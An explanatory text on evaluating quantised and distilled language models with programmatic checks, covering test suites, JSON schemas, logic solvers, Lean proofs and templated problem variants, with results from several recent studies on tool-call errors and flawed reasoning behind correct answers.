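*Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) describes a quantised cache that adjusts its precision while the model runs, and compares it with a 16-bit cache on the same prompts. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, the two caches scored about the same at 128,000 tokens, but the quantised cache scored 6.9 points lower at 8,000. Storing the cached values at 16 bits instead of 4 reduced the gap to 0.4 points. Limiting the error inside attention therefore did not guarantee the same task results.

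## Checking written reasoning, code and tool calls by program

Suppose an original model and its quantised copy both simplify 16/64 to 1/4. The original divides the top and bottom by 16, while the copy crosses out the two sixes, a method that would wrongly turn 26/64 into 2/4. A benchmark that compares only final answers would mark both models right, but a check on the steps would pass only the original.

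A program can make such a check when someone can state the rule exactly. The table lists four common kinds.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | A program, and inputs with known outputs | The program is right on those inputs | Faults on other inputs |
| Schema | A structured reply, and a list of allowed fields and values | The reply has the right form | Wrong content in the right form |
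| Logic solver | Premises and a conclusion, written as formulas | The conclusion follows from the premises | Formulas that don't match the original sentences |
| Proof assistant | A formal statement and its proof | The statement is true | A statement that doesn't match the original claim |

Test suites and schemas can check a model's output directly. A person or, often, another language model usually has to translate ordinary sentences into formal ones before a logic solver or proof assistant can check them, and a mistake in translation can make the result worthless.

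### Running code against tests

Passing a test suite shows only that the code works on the inputs tested. For example, a function meant to find the largest number in a list might start with zero as its largest value so far. It would correctly return 8 for the list 3, 8, 5, but would return 0 instead of −2 for the list −4, −2.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compares four coding models with their 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies. Each model tried 115 competition problems in Python three times. It could run draft programs up to five times per problem, and its final program had to pass every official test.

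No copy was significantly less accurate than its original after correction for the number of comparisons. The largest drop was in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, which succeeded in 48 of 345 attempts at 16 bits and 37 with AWQ. With so few successes, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss.

The way the models reached their solutions changed much more. These are the results for the Qwen model with 7 billion weights:

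| Version | Solved without running code | Solved after running code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| AWQ | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| GPTQ | 3 | 20 | 23 |

The totals are similar, but nearly all of the copies' successes came after they had run code. With an earlier version of Devstral, by contrast, the GPTQ copy tried to run code less often than the original, on 21.4% of problems compared with 42.0%, although most of these calls were malformed. Devstral's copies also had fewer crashes than the original, but more wrong answers and timeouts.

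### Tool calls and structured output

To use a tool, a model writes the tool's name and the details it needs, often in JSON, a text format with named fields. A schema states which fields must be present and what each may contain. Suppose a customer asks to cancel order 1182 and the model writes:

```
{"tool": "cancel_order", "order_id": 1128}
```

This passes a schema that requires a known tool and a whole number, but it cancels the wrong order.

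Software can also enforce a schema as the model writes, by blocking any token that would break it. According to *The Constraint Tax* (2026), enforcement made more of small models' outputs valid, but errors shifted from invalid outputs to valid ones with the wrong content. Verma found that enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. A comparison should therefore also keep enforcement the same for both models, and report validity and correctness separately.

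A rejected reply may still contain the right answer. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) reports that some models made their JSON invalid by putting formatting marks around it. Removing the marks fixed most of these replies from Claude Sonnet 5 but fewer than half of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. The rest had other faults too.

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) measured how much format errors add to the apparent damage from compression. They pruned and quantised eight models and asked for the same answers in several formats. When compression had roughly halved the score, strict marking of JSON replies showed a loss 1.0 to 1.8 times as large as marking the content alone. When the model had to write its answer twice with a comma between, the ratio was 2.0 to 2.3. Rounding to 4 bits usually does much less damage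 than this, so the ratios may not apply to ordinary 4-bit copies.

Errors in tool calls can also increase without changing the final score. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested original models and their 4-bit copies in simulated customer-service conversations. In the telecoms tasks, the model had a list of tools it could use, and the customer had others, such as one for switching a phone to aeroplane mode. A program recorded every call the model made to a tool that was not on its list. The table shows the results for Gemma-4-31B.

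| | 16-bit original | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Calls to tools not on the list | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Conversations that used up the error limit | 5 of 456 | 46 of 456 |

The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, which let the copy recover from most of its extra errors. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores from the same conversations with a limit of two, the gap between the two models grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. The copy mostly made the same mistakes as the original, but more often. All but 3 of its 1,646 calls to unlisted tools named a tool that the original had also wrongly called.

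This was the worst of ten combinations of model and task, and only one other showed a significant rise in errors. Reminding the Gemma copy of its tool list after each failed call cut the share of unlisted calls to 2.9% and raised its score to 71.3%. The original scored 68.9% with the same reminder.

Letting a model correct a malformed tool call can affect its success rate more than the number of bits does. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested tool use in Polish and found that a model with 7 billion weights did about as well at 3 bits as at 8. One chance to correct a malformed step raised this model's success rate at 8 bits from 44.8% to 56.7%, but made no difference to a model with 11 billion weights at 8 or 3 bits.

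The choice of which tasks to count can reverse a result. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compares how well 8-bit and 4-bit copies recover when a tool fails. With one of the five prompts, the 4-bit Llama copy was 17.5 points better when each copy was scored only on tasks it could complete with working tools. On the nine tasks that both could complete, they were equal. Over all 20 tasks, the 8-bit copy was 28.3 points better, mainly because it could complete many more of them when the tools worked.

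### Logic solvers

A logic solver looks for values that make a list of formulas true. To check whether a conclusion follows from premises, a program gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If no values satisfy them all, the conclusion follows. If the solver finds values that do, they are a counterexample. The solver may also run out of time, as a network verifier may.

Suppose a model reads "Orders over £50 ship free" and "Ana's order shipped free", and concludes that Ana's order was over £50. The solver receives:

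- amount > 50 → free
- free
- amount ≤ 50

A £30 order that shipped free satisfies all three formulas, so the conclusion doesn't follow. But if the translator reverses the first formula to "free → amount > 50", the solver correctly finds no counterexample to the formulas it was given, and the bad inference passes.

### Translating steps into Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A completed proof shows that the formal statement is true, but not that the statement means the same as the sentence it was translated from.

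The most obvious translation of the copy's work on 16/64 is:

```
example : (16 : ℚ) / 64 = 1 / 4 := by norm_num
```

The symbol ℚ tells Lean that these are fractions, and `norm_num` does the arithmetic. Lean accepts the line because the equation is true, so the copy passes. The translation has left out the faulty method. A faithful version would state the rule that the copy used, which is that for any non-zero digits a, b and c,

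(10a + b) / (10b + c) = a / c

Lean can disprove the rule that cancelling a digit shared by the top and bottom leaves a fraction unchanged, because cancelling the 6s in 26/64 gives 2/4, which is a different value. It can also prove the original model's rule, that dividing the top and bottom by the same non-zero number leaves a fraction unchanged.

A small translation error can matter. Without the ℚ, Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers and rounds each division down, so both sides become 0 and Lean would also accept 16/64 = 1/5.

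Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, studied how often translation fails. One model wrote 32 solutions to each of 378 competition problems, and another translated the most common answers into Lean. Lean proved at least one answer for 28% of the problems. After one person checked 45 examples by hand, the researchers estimated that only about 43% of the proved statements faithfully expressed the problem. For one problem whose answer was 129, the translating model wrote only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129.

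A missing proof is also weak evidence that an answer is wrong, since the translation may contain a syntax error or the search for a proof may run out of time. Using a translator trained specifically for Lean raised the share of problems with a proved answer from 28% to 79%, even though the mathematical solutions were the same. Two models' pass rates are therefore comparable only if the same translator handles both.

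Several systems are designed to separate translation errors from mathematical ones. *Magenta* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a Lean statement matches the question and the proposed answer. The model should approve a faithful statement of a wrong answer, leaving Lean to check the mathematics. *FaithSieve* (2026) splits written steps into smaller ones, because a single step often combines several operations. *LeanPRM* (2026) distinguishes failures caused by false reasoning from those caused by Lean syntax. All three use language models for part of this work, so they can still make translation errors.

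### Bad steps behind right answers

No published study seems to have used a formal step check to compare an original with its quantised copy, or a teacher with its student, on problems that both answer correctly. The closest is *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025), which quantised Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and used five language models to find the first faulty step in each wrong solution. People settled the cases where the five disagreed too much.

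Misunderstandings of the problem made up 59.6% of the originals' errors. Misapplied methods and calculation slips made up a larger share of the copies' errors than of the originals'. But the researchers counted all of the originals' errors, and counted the copies' errors only on problems the originals had answered correctly. Those problems are easier, which alone could change the mix of errors. The researchers also left out right answers, so they would have missed the crossed-out sixes.

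Even without compression, models may often reach right answers through bad steps. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, used language models to score the reasoning steps of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of right answers contained enough flawed reasoning to fail the scoring.

These figures depend heavily on the judges. In *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, an expert reviewed the faults that automatic checks had reported. A language model reported 15 faults in correct answers, but only 7 were real. A program that checked only the arithmetic reported 189 faults, of which 171 were real. Together, the two found only 36% of the flawed steps in correct answers.

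For distilled models, Ramesh and colleagues give examples but don't count how often they occur. One student reached its teacher's correct answer by entirely different steps. Another followed its teacher's steps closely but calculated 28 × 4 as 56. Similarity to the teacher's wording is therefore a poor test of whether a student's steps are valid.

Distillation may teach a model bad steps. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, kept about 283,000 solutions from each of two teachers because the final answers were right. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, also filtered teachers' solutions by final answer. A solution that reached the right answer by a wrong step, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, would pass either filter and become training data.

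An experiment could fill this gap by comparing the models' solutions to problems that both answer correctly. A program would check the arithmetic, and Lean would check the rules behind each step. The same translator would convert both models' solutions without knowing which model wrote each one, and a person would audit samples of the passes and failures. Researchers could then apply McNemar's test to the problems on which only one model took an invalid step. If that happened on 10% of problems, showing that the models are equivalent within 2 percentage points would take about 2,140 problems. Running the original twice would measure how much results vary between runs of the same model.

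The results should also include the number of solutions the translator couldn't translate. Suppose both models' steps are all valid, but the translator can translate 80% of the original's solutions and only 60% of the copy's. Counting untranslated solutions as invalid would make the copy look 20 percentage points worse.

### Fresh problems from templates

A program can sometimes expose a bad method by changing the numbers in a problem, without reading the working. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. There are 360 fractions below 1 of this form, where the top and bottom each have two non-zero digits and the second digit of the top is the same as the first digit of the bottom. Crossing out the repeated digit gives the right value for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A test that drew from all 360 would quickly catch a copy that used this method.

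*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applies this idea to 100 questions from GSM8K. *LPDS* (2026) describes each template as having variables for names and numbers, limits on their values, and a worked solution that lets a program calculate the new answer. An early Gemma model with 7 billion weights scored 50.0% on the original questions and 25.6% on the variants. It may have memorised some of the original questions, or the new numbers may have been harder to work with.

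In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) compared original models with pruned copies by having them sort random lists of 8, 16 or 32 numbers. A program checked the results.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, pruned | Sorting, original | Sorting, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 51.9% | 60.1% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.8% | 30.3% | 23.1% | 9.9% |

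Both copies lost a larger share of their sorting score than of their GSM8K score. The lists were random, so the copies couldn't have memorised the answers. But sorting also requires a perfect list, so the larger loss doesn't prove that memorised answers had kept the GSM8K scores up.

Wang and Bagci generated addition problems with two, three or four numbers. Each extra number made the task more fragile in all 20 combinations of model and damage they report.

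Testers could give a quantised copy and its original the same variants of each problem and group the results by template. If the original solved all 20 variants of one problem and the copy solved only 12, the copy would be less reliable at the method, a loss that a single question might not reveal.

### Writing formal proofs

Translation is unnecessary if a model is given a formal statement and writes its proof in Lean. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion weights proved 93.0% of a set of competition problems, and one with 4 billion proved 89.8%. The smaller model is not a quantised copy of the larger one, and there seems to be no published comparison of a proof-writing model with its own quantised copy.

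Such a comparison should report success on the first attempt. Both Pythagoras-Prover results are based on allowing 2,048 attempts per problem, which could hide a large drop in the success rate per attempt. If rounding halved a model's chance of proving a statement from 1% to 0.5% per attempt, the copy would still have a more than 99.99% chance of proving it at least once in 2,048 independent attempts.

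### Requests without a formal rule

A program can check that a condolence letter has fewer than 200 words and names the right person. There is no formal rule for judging whether the letter's tone is kind, so these checks would not show whether compression had made a model's letters colder.

Programmatic checks can also misclassify refusals and miss cases where a model should have refused. If the software expects JSON and the model declines in an ordinary sentence, the check records a format error. If the model agrees to write malware, it passes the test suite as long as the malware works.

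Confidence is invisible to them too. The answer 1/4 gets the same verdict whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.
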